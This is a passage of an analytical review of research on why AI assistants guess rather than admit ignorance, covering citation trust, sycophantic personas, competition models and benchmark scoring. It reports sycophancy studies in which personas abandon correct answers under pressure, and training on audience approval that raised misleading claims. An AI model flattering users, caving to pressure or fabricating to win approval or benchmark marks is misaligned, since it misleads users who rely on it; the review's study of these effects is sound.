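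These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The findings about readers should stay accurate for longer than those about the models, though people may have become more sceptical or more trusting as they have used assistants more.

### Citations that few people open

A citation looks like a better signal of accuracy than a confident tone because users can check it. But a false citation is risky for the provider only if users do check.

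Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions and unrelated to the answer. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but still more than answers with none. Participants checked a citation in just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). Those who checked reported lower trust, although the experiment can't show whether checking caused the doubt or doubt prompted the checking.

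Votes on real questions show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports votes from a public website where people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and chose the better one. Across more than 12,000 votes, users favoured longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were linked to winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in the study's model of the votes). In an otherwise even contest, one extra unit of either on the study's scale was associated with a rise in an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

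Experts who can open the sources vote differently. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, researchers preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations, and length swayed them less than half as much as it swayed Search Arena's users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while drawing on a wider range of sources raised an answer's chance by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. The study did not separate expertise from access to the sources, and both probably matter. Extra citations can therefore count against an assistant whose users know the literature, even though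 they may impress the public.

### The gap between accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of an assistant's accuracy with how much people like it. Naveed and Fain, two researchers at Duke University, created four personas from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

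- The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it, and to stay respectful.
- The baseline persona had no added instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona agreed with the user even against its own knowledge, and backed down whenever the user objected.

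The personas were about equally accurate on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with no user present. Naveed and Fain then had a simulated user keep pressing them for a different answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one persona and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table show how much higher each persona scored than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

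| Persona | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective persona less than the baseline, though they did not strongly distrust it. Its average trust rating was 3.73, against 4.26 for the baseline. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable. On one set of questions about AI research, the baseline agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective persona and 90% for the hard-sycophantic one.

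Conversations with the objective persona had no clear advantage in their results either, so users who judged the assistants by results would have had little reason to prefer the accurate one. People changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions with either persona. Their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, though the evidence for an overall difference between personas was borderline. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the personas, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between personas.

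The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so no participant gave the hard-sycophantic persona a high mark after seeing it abandon a correct answer. Policy questions also have no answer key, so the objective persona could hardly have earned credit for accuracy. The objective persona was instructed to disagree when necessary, skip praise, keep answers short and admit uncertainty, while the soft-sycophantic persona was instructed to minimise expressions of doubt. Participants may have disliked the disagreement, the brusque manner or the hedging, and the study can't show which.

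### Agreement and overconfidence

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user, and overconfidence means overstating how certain an answer is. An assistant can do both, as when it assures an investor that a bad plan cannot fail. But when a user pushes back, an overconfident assistant insists on a wrong answer, whereas a sycophantic one gives up even a right answer, as the hard-sycophantic persona did. An assistant that makes up a date when asked for a stranger's birthday is overconfident but not sycophantic, because the user has given no opinion to agree with.

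A sycophantic chatbot can mislead users without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. Participants told a chatbot their guess, and it gave them another example. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8, 10, 12, which fits both the real rule and the wrong guess. With the ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, and their average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

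A chatbot that picks examples to match the user's guess will produce 8, 10, 12 whether or not the guess is right, so the example should not change the user's belief. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational user who assumes the examples are unbiased will grow surer of a wrong idea. A confident tone encourages the same error in reasoning.

Research on sycophancy supports part of the case about overconfidence. It shows that people can approve of an assistant that serves them badly, and that they don't automatically discount evidence that took no effort to produce. It does not show that they like overstated certainty, because they may just enjoy agreement. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence on that question, since only the hedge differed between its groups.

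### When users value doubt

Even that experiment may exaggerate how much users dislike doubt, because it placed the hedges at random. Participants who found the first-person hedges unhelpful were therefore correct in a sense. Assistant C in the first section expressed doubt about its 20 least reliable answers, so its user knew which ones to check. If it had hedged on 20 answers at random, the hedged and unhedged answers would both have been right 76% of the time, and the hedges would not have helped the user decide which answers to check.

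When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, participants estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, those who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that the model may be wrong is of limited use to people without a better source, and the participants had none.

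There is also evidence that people can approve of honest doubt. Moore and Bazerman report research by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons in which advisers lost credibility by claiming certainty about outcomes such as the result of a match. The most credible advice stated a probability with confidence, as in "I'm confident there is an 85% chance". Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of a conversational music recommender in which accurate statements of confidence increased trust the most. In their own study, impersonal hedges did not reduce people's desire to use the search engine.

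People seem to welcome doubt when they already know the question is uncertain, when the assistant says how unsure it is, and when they soon find out whether it was right. A listener can judge a recommended song within a minute, but a tenant who asks whether a lease clause is enforceable expects a yes or a no and may never learn the truth. An assistant that admits it isn't sure can then easily look worse than one that gives a definite answer.

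## Whether competition rewards answering over admitting ignorance

When an assistant isn't sure whether a lease clause is enforceable, it can say so or guess. Its provider influences that choice in training through the answering threshold, which is how confident the assistant must be before it answers. Competition can lower the threshold, because a user who gets an "I don't know" can ask another assistant. It can also raise the threshold, because a user who compares two answers is more likely to notice that one is wrong.

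### Where a provider would set the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a right answer is worth 1 to the user, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is zero or more when p ≥ L/(1 + L). If L is 3, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

A provider that wants to keep its users will calculate differently. To users, a wrong answer seems worth −L if they notice the error, which they do with probability d, and +1 if they don't, so an answer seems worth 1 − (1 − p) × d × (1 + L) on average. When the assistant abstains, the provider loses s because some users leave for a rival. Answering is therefore the better choice for the provider when p ≥ 1 − (1 + s) / (d(1 + L)). If this threshold is negative, the provider does best by answering everything.

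The table sets L at 3 and applies each threshold to 100 questions on which the assistant's chance of being right runs evenly from 0% to 100%.

| Case | d | s | Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | True value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the user | – | – | 0.75 | 25 | 3 | 12.5 |
| No rivals | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Rivals take users after abstentions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75 | 28 | −37.5 |
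| Comparing rivals also raises d | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 47 | 11 | 2.9 |

In the third row, the user would be better off with no assistant but would be unlikely to realise it. Someone who notices half of the errors would value that assistant's answers at 18.75 in total, the same value they would give the answers in the first row. Even a slight dislike of abstentions would then make them choose the worse assistant.

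Whatever the value of L, competition raises the threshold only if d grows by a larger proportion than 1 + s. In the example, 1 + s grows by half, so d has to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.75. If abstentions still drove users away, even perfect detection would not restore the efficient threshold of 0.75. With d at 1 and s at 0.5, the provider's threshold would be 0.63.

If a second assistant's answer exposes four in five of the errors that a user would otherwise miss, users would have to compare answers on more than 60% of their questions to bring d above 0.75. If they compared answers as rarely as people checked citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, about one answer in ten, d would rise only to 0.54 and the threshold would be 0.31. Users also can't detect a mistake by comparing answers when both assistants make it.

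Providers can end up worse off too. Suppose two rival assistants each have a 40% chance of being right on a question, and d is 0.5. An answer seems worth −0.2 to users. If one assistant answers and the other abstains, users worth 0.5 move to the one that answered. The table shows one provider's payoff.

| | Rival abstains | Rival answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −0.5 |
| Answer | 0.3 | −0.2 |

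Each provider gets 0.3 more by answering than by abstaining, whatever its rival does. Both therefore answer and get −0.2 each, although both would have got 0 by abstaining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The user loses more than either provider, because an answer with a 40% chance of being right is worth −1.4 to the user.

The illustration probably understates one benefit of competition, because it assumes that an error the user notices harms the provider equally with or without rivals. A monopolist can ignore complaints more easily because its users have nowhere else to go.

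### Competing advisers and forecasters

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) found that people selling advice were more overconfident when they had rivals. In one experiment the advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser had a customer to themselves. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell. The advisers without rivals correspond to the second row of the first table, where s is zero, and those with rivals to the third.

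In a third study, Radzevick and Moore let the advisers vary in quality, and competition still drove overconfidence, even though one might expect good advisers to do better by being candid when their rivals are worse. The exaggeration may be partly deliberate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit from it. According to a press report on Moore's research, reposted as Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, customers would even forgive a confident adviser's poor record. If so, noticing errors is not enough unless customers also act on them.

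These experiments measured how sure people sounded, not their threshold for answering at all. The two are closely related, since an adviser who would lose a sale by sounding doubtful would presumably also lose it by declining to answer.

Forecasters can have a reason to exaggerate even when everyone later learns the truth. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters in such a way that they expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a forecaster who also wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe.

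Suppose two forecasters both believe that the chance of rain is 70%. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A forecaster who states 71% instead of 70% adds only 0.0001 to their expected penalty. But if their rival honestly states 70%, they now win whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time, instead of tying. The rival has the same reason to go to 72%. If both care only about winning, neither has a reason to stop before 100%.

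Better detection would not stop these forecasters from exaggerating, because their forecasts are already fully checked against the outcome. They exaggerate because they are rewarded for doing better than someone else. Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision maker can correct for the exaggeration and recover a more useful probability. The correction requires some knowledge of how the forecasters compete, which a company buying forecasts might have but a person asking a chatbot about a rash would not.

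### Models trained to win customers

Language models can learn the same behaviour from an audience's choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

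The models had instructions to remain truthful, and another model, GPT-4o, checked their results for false or misleading claims. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

The table shows the results of text feedback. The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

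| Task | Model | Win rate | Misleading, before | Misleading, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The most striking result is for Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled and all three runs of the check gave similar results. For Llama, however, disinformation fell by more than a quarter. The sales results are much weaker than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, and in two of the three runs of the check the rate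 was 2.54% both before and after training.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and other demographic facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But the simulated audience used to train the models saw the messages and not the facts behind them, so d was close to zero. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. The experiment also compares trained models with untrained ones, and a monopolist that trained its model to please people might get similar results.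 The experiment therefore shows what happens when a provider optimises for approval from people who can't check, which competition makes more likely but is not the only cause of.

### An expert, a quack and a judge

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) makes the best theoretical case for competition. It studies reputational cheap talk, in which speakers care only about seeming well informed and send messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot verify.

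In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a judge has to choose between two speakers, an expert who knows the right answer and a quack who knows nothing. The speakers know which is which, but the judge does not. Both answer at the same time, and each wants only to be chosen. The judge wants to choose the expert and has a rough idea of the right answer. In the main application, the speakers are two chatbots, only one of which has the source or tool the question requires, and the judge is a person comparing their replies.

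Suppose the right answer is a number from 0 to 100, such as the percentage of tenants who win a certain kind of dispute, and every value is equally likely. The judge has a rough estimate that is never off by more than 20 points. If the estimate is 75, the truth must lie between 55 and 95, so an answer of 30 exposes the quack. But if the quack says 60 and the expert says 85, both answers are plausible and the judge can't tell who is the expert.

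Hörner and Onuchic prove that this game has an equilibrium in which the expert always tells the truth (an equilibrium is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own). The quack matches the distribution of true answers, so if a tenth of true answers are above 90, a tenth of the quack's are too. Two plausible answers are therefore equally likely to be the expert's, and the judge loses nothing by favouring either one.

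If the judge settled these ties by tossing a coin, the quack would always give an answer between 40 and 60. Middling answers are plausible more often than extreme ones because the truth can lie on either side of them. But a judge who expected this would know that any plausible answer outside that range came from the expert, and would stop tossing a coin. To keep the quack imitating the full range of true answers, the judge has to favour the answer further from 50.

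| Quack's answer | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of winning if a coin settles ties | Chance of winning a tie in the equilibrium | Overall chance of winning in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20% | 43% | 17% |
| 80 | 35% | 17.5% | 50% | 17% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 87% | 17% |

The last column is the same in every row, so the quack gains nothing on average by swapping one answer for another. The same swap is worse for the expert, because the true answer is certain to be plausible and a false one might not be, so the expert tells the truth. "Extreme" here refers to how unexpected an answer is, not its tone, so the judge is not rewarding confidence.

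The judge chooses the expert 83% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic show that no other procedure would do better, including a debate between the speakers or a selection rule announced in advance. The expert also tells the truth in several variations of the game. If true answers cluster around the middle, the quack avoids the extremes but the expert stays honest. If the judge starts out 60% sure that a particular speaker is the expert, and that speaker is the quack, the quack's answers stay between 17 and 83. A well-known brand's made-up answers should therefore be safer and more believable than an unknown rival's.

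An earlier model, published by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in 2006, gave a less hopeful result. Hörner and Onuchic use it as their main contrast. In this model, the speaker's reward is the listener's opinion of the speaker's expertise. Such speakers generally do not tell the truth, because they slant their reports towards what the listener already believes.

Suppose a good adviser always knows which of two options is right, while a bad one guesses. The listener thinks each kind of adviser is equally likely, and one option is right 90% of the time. If the listener never learns the truth, they will think the adviser has a 64% chance of being good after hearing the expected answer, and a 17% chance after hearing the unexpected one. A good adviser who knows the unexpected answer is right would therefore look better by not giving it.

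This result does not hold in Hörner and Onuchic's model because the judge there chooses one speaker. When two speakers look equally credible, a reward based on the judge's opinion must treat them equally, which has the same effect as tossing a coin. A judge who chooses between them can favour the less expected answer.

### How well the game describes AI assistants

The game has no option to abstain, so it cannot directly show whether competition discourages "I don't know", but adding the option makes it fairly clear that competition does. A quack who admitted ignorance would always lose to an expert who answered, whereas a quack who guesses wins 17% of the time. The competition that keeps the expert honest therefore gives the quack a reason to hallucinate, and in the equilibrium the quack always does. If the judge's behaviour stayed the same, the quack would do better to abstain only if the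 penalty for being exposed as a quack exceeded about 0.29 of the value of winning.

The judge also has to choose one of the speakers. Hörner and Onuchic note that a judge who could commit to a rule and could choose neither speaker would always be able to find the expert, because both speakers know who it is. Such a rule is unlikely to help with AI assistants, since a company usually doesn't know whether a rival's model has the answer to a particular question.

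The detection rate, d, is the share of the quack's answers that the judge can rule out. It depends largely on the judge's own knowledge, and it falls quickly as the judge's idea of the right answer gets rougher.

| Judge's idea is out by at most | Quack's answers exposed (d) | Judge chooses the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 90% | 95% |
| 20 points | 65% | 83% |
| 50 points | 33% | 67% |

Someone asking for a stranger's birthday doesn't know which dates are plausible, so they would choose the right speaker only half the time. The expert would still have no reason to lie, but honesty would no longer attract customers.

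The game also assumes that one speaker is better informed. Truth-telling survives if the quack has some information, as long as it is only a less precise version of the expert's. But the proof fails if each speaker has independent information. Real assistants seem closer to that case, because Jackson and colleagues found that different assistants lead in different subjects. On some questions neither assistant knows the answer, so the user is choosing between two quacks. Hörner and Onuchic leave open what happens with more than two speakers, and whether competition among quacks would lead to more extreme claims.

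It is also doubtful that people settle ties as the equilibrium requires, by leaning towards the answer they found less expected, and by the right amount, when they gain nothing from doing so. Hörner and Onuchic cite experiments that suggest they don't. In one, people thought politically congenial news was more likely to come from a truthful source. In another, many people failed to identify the expert when they compared expert advice with populist advice. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which both speakers' messages are meaningless and the judge picks at random. The theorem shows that competition can support honest answers, but it may not do so with real users.

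### Providers with opposing biases

A different argument for competition does not require any provider to be honest. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a user who can choose among several AI providers, each with its own interests. They assume that some weighted average of those interests is close to the user's own. In one example, a doctor has several AI advisers, each favouring a different company's drugs. The advisers share the goal of patient recovery, and their biases cancel out because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another.

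Suppose two companies each have an adviser, whose payoff is the patient's health score, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug or minus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes the other company's. The doctor currently relies on adviser A, which always recommends A's drug, and the average health score is 0.7. Adviser B therefore gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. An honest adviser would recommend each drug half the time and raise the average health score to 0.9. If B offered honest advice, the doctor would switch to it and B would get 0.9, so the biased market is not stable.

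Collina and colleagues prove this in general. A user who picks the single best provider does almost as well in every equilibrium as with a provider that completely shared the user's interests. The shortfall is at most twice the error in the assumption about the average. Their experiments also support that assumption in some settings. They made 100 variants of a prompt for judging ethical scenarios, and a weighted mix of the resulting judgments matched the target better than any single variant.

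The proof depends on the doctor switching to B, which happens because users in the model can see how each provider's assistant behaves before they choose. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn this from the product's name and its past responses to them and others. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital that runs a long trial. But where users miss most errors, a more honest assistant may look no better than the one they have, in which case its provider gains nothing by offering it.

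Biases also need to point in different directions, because averaging does not remove a bias that every provider shares. Drug companies want to sell different drugs, but AI companies may all benefit when people rely on an answer instead of checking it. In this model, providers also care about what the user ends up doing and get no reward for being chosen. That fits a company trying to steer a doctor's prescriptions better than one competing for subscribers.

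Competition may lower the average quality users receive even when they can judge quality perfectly. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. Each platform offers a model that suits one group better, and average quality is 0.85. When a third model appears that is good enough for both groups, both platforms adopt it, and average quality falls slightly, to 0.84.

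### Which effect is stronger

Rivals make an assistant more careful if they do more to help users notice its errors than to draw users away when it declines to answer. This is most likely when users ask several assistants the same question, know enough to reject a bad answer, and switch when they find one. It also helps if at least one rival can answer correctly, because otherwise users may only be comparing guesses.

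The penalty for abstaining, s, also depends on the user. It is high for someone who wants any answer now, and it may be negative for a professional who would rather hear "I don't know" than act on a wrong answer. The provider would choose the efficient threshold if users who notice 80% of errors valued an abstention at 0.2, a fifth of the value of a right answer.

The last table applies the formula to three invented customers, again with L at 3.

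| Customer | d without rivals | d with rivals | s with rivals | Threshold without rivals | Threshold with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant who knows no law | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Amateur investor who seldom compares | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Law firm that tests several assistants | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The tenant notices so few errors that even a monopolist's assistant would answer everything, so competition can't lower the threshold for answering. Competition harms the investor most, who notices enough errors to restrain a monopolist but compares assistants too seldom to restrain competing providers. The law firm gets a more careful assistant under competition because the firm can test rival assistants. If one model serves all three customers, the tenant is better off when the provider sets the threshold to win law firms.

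## How benchmarks and leaderboards reward guessing

Few tenants or amateur investors can test an assistant for themselves, but anyone can look up its scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the results, and a leaderboard ranks models by their marks. Published scores serve as a proxy for the reliability that users can't see, so providers have a reason to build models that score well under the marking rule.

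Providers watch the rankings. In early September 2026, after Meta released its Muse Spark 1.3 model, the company's chief AI officer taunted Google online, writing "gemini who?", according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Meta's model had just passed all of Google's on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Google's best stood tenth. In a talk published as Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), a co-founder of Artificial Analysis said that its website helps millions of people choose between AI products, and that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all referred to its work in recent launches.

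Most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that this rule helps hallucination persist. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. In November 2025 the team asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

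### Facts that appear only once

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces false statements even when every sentence in the text is true. A model can learn spelling from many examples because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can only guess it.

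"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often pretrained models hallucinate. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. About 20% of later birthday questions will then be about people whose birthday the model has never seen, and a guess at one of these is wrong 364 times in 365. The pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least roughly 20% of birthday questions. Models seldom get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it many times.

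A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be bad at predicting its training text, which is all that pretraining rewards. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the text does not solve the problem, since the proof already covers text that contains many of them.

Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result that covers other kinds of error. Any language model can classify statements as true or false if one counts as true whatever the model finds probable enough. A model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. If a model can only guess at random which unfamiliar birthdays are correct, it misclassifies half of them, so nearly all the unfamiliar birthdays it writes will be false.

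Models also invent references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned several times online, so rare facts are not the only cause of errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorems describe a model straight after pretraining. Later training can teach it to abstain, which is why OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. The theorems therefore don't explain why models still guess after later training.

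### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under right-or-wrong marking, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a mark on average and an abstention earns nothing. Over 365 such questions, a model that guesses will, on average, gain one mark and make 364 false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

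Scoring by accuracy alone can also rank the wrong model first. When Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, o4-mini again scored higher on accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%, despite making more than three times as many errors. They then told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more questions correctly, but abstaining had lowered its score in the first run.

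Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies to real requests out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, and a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the rule does less harm in some of them than in others. SWE-bench asks models to fix faults in real software. Programmers can test a fix before they use it, so a failed attempt wastes little more than their time. The rule matters more in tests of knowledge such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Its results also include how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly and always claimed 0% confidence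 would be perfectly calibrated.

### Telling the model what an error costs

One remedy is to deduct marks for wrong answers, as examiners have long done with students. If a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer loses L marks and abstaining earns zero, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). The same threshold suits a user who weighs errors the same way. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty varies because a made-up acronym does less harm than an overstated lift capacity, and an ordinary test question doesn't indicate which penalty applies.

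An open rubric can also offer partial credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each mark and dividing by 0.25 turns these into 1, 0 and −3, so 75% credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Either way, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change which methods look worth adopting. They added a simple consistency check to four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention how answers would be marked. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the two scores, to within about a point.

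| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Score with a penalty of 1, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

With the check, Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. For all four models, a developer would reject the check based on accuracy alone but adopt it based on the penalised score.

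When the questions stated the rule, the check raised all four models' scores under both kinds of marking. Gemini's score rose from 0.71 to 0.73 with no penalty and from 0.46 to 0.55 with a penalty of 1. The gain with no penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because the check worked differently in that case. The models were told never to abstain, so each one picked the better of its two answers.

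Stating the penalty did not make the models abstain often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one, and a provider would have to pay for the extra calls even though its users would not see them.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before answering, so ordinary benchmark questions are closer to real use than questions that state a penalty for wrong answers. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because a model could learn to hold back whenever a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing in everyday conversation. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1962".

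The experiment shows which method each score favours, but not how companies decide. OpenAI's record is mixed evidence for the theory, since the company replaced o4-mini with a model that scored lower on accuracy but made far fewer errors.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

AA-Omniscience already applies part of this idea. Its net score amounts to a penalty of 1 for each error, but the rubric is only partly open because Jackson and colleagues don't tell the models how much worse an error is than an abstention.

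With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer harms a tenant three times as much as a right one helps, a model that maximised this score would answer too often, because it would answer questions where its chance of being right is only between 50% and 75%. Jackson and colleagues have considered halving the penalty, because a model that refuses every question can currently outrank many that attempt answers. That would lower the threshold to 33% and encourage more guessing.

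At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon still led Artificial Analysis's results with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. The best score a year earlier was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, which got about 36% of questions right and 31% wrong. The newer scores also come from a harder set of 3,000 questions, from which Artificial Analysis had removed many that models found easy.

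The benchmark's hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is a share of only the questions that the model did not get right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1 on the earlier question set. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions, and the hallucination rate applies only to the 32.8% of all questions that it did not get right.

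| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published hallucination rate | wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 72.6% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 72.6% × 32.8% | 23.8% |
| Wrong answers among questions attempted | 23.8% ÷ 93.4% | 25.5% |

A user who wants to know how often Fable 5.1's answers to such questions are wrong needs the last figure, about one in four. Even critics of leaderboards confuse these measures. The website Live in the Future divided GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate by its 57% accuracy and concluded that the model gives about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one. The correct ratio from those figures is about 0.65.

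The published rate can also rise when a model learns more. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong has a rate of 50%. If it learns 15 more answers and makes the same 20 errors, its rate rises to 80%. Buyers who want a single number should prefer the net score, which would rise from 40 to 55.

### What the combined index rewards

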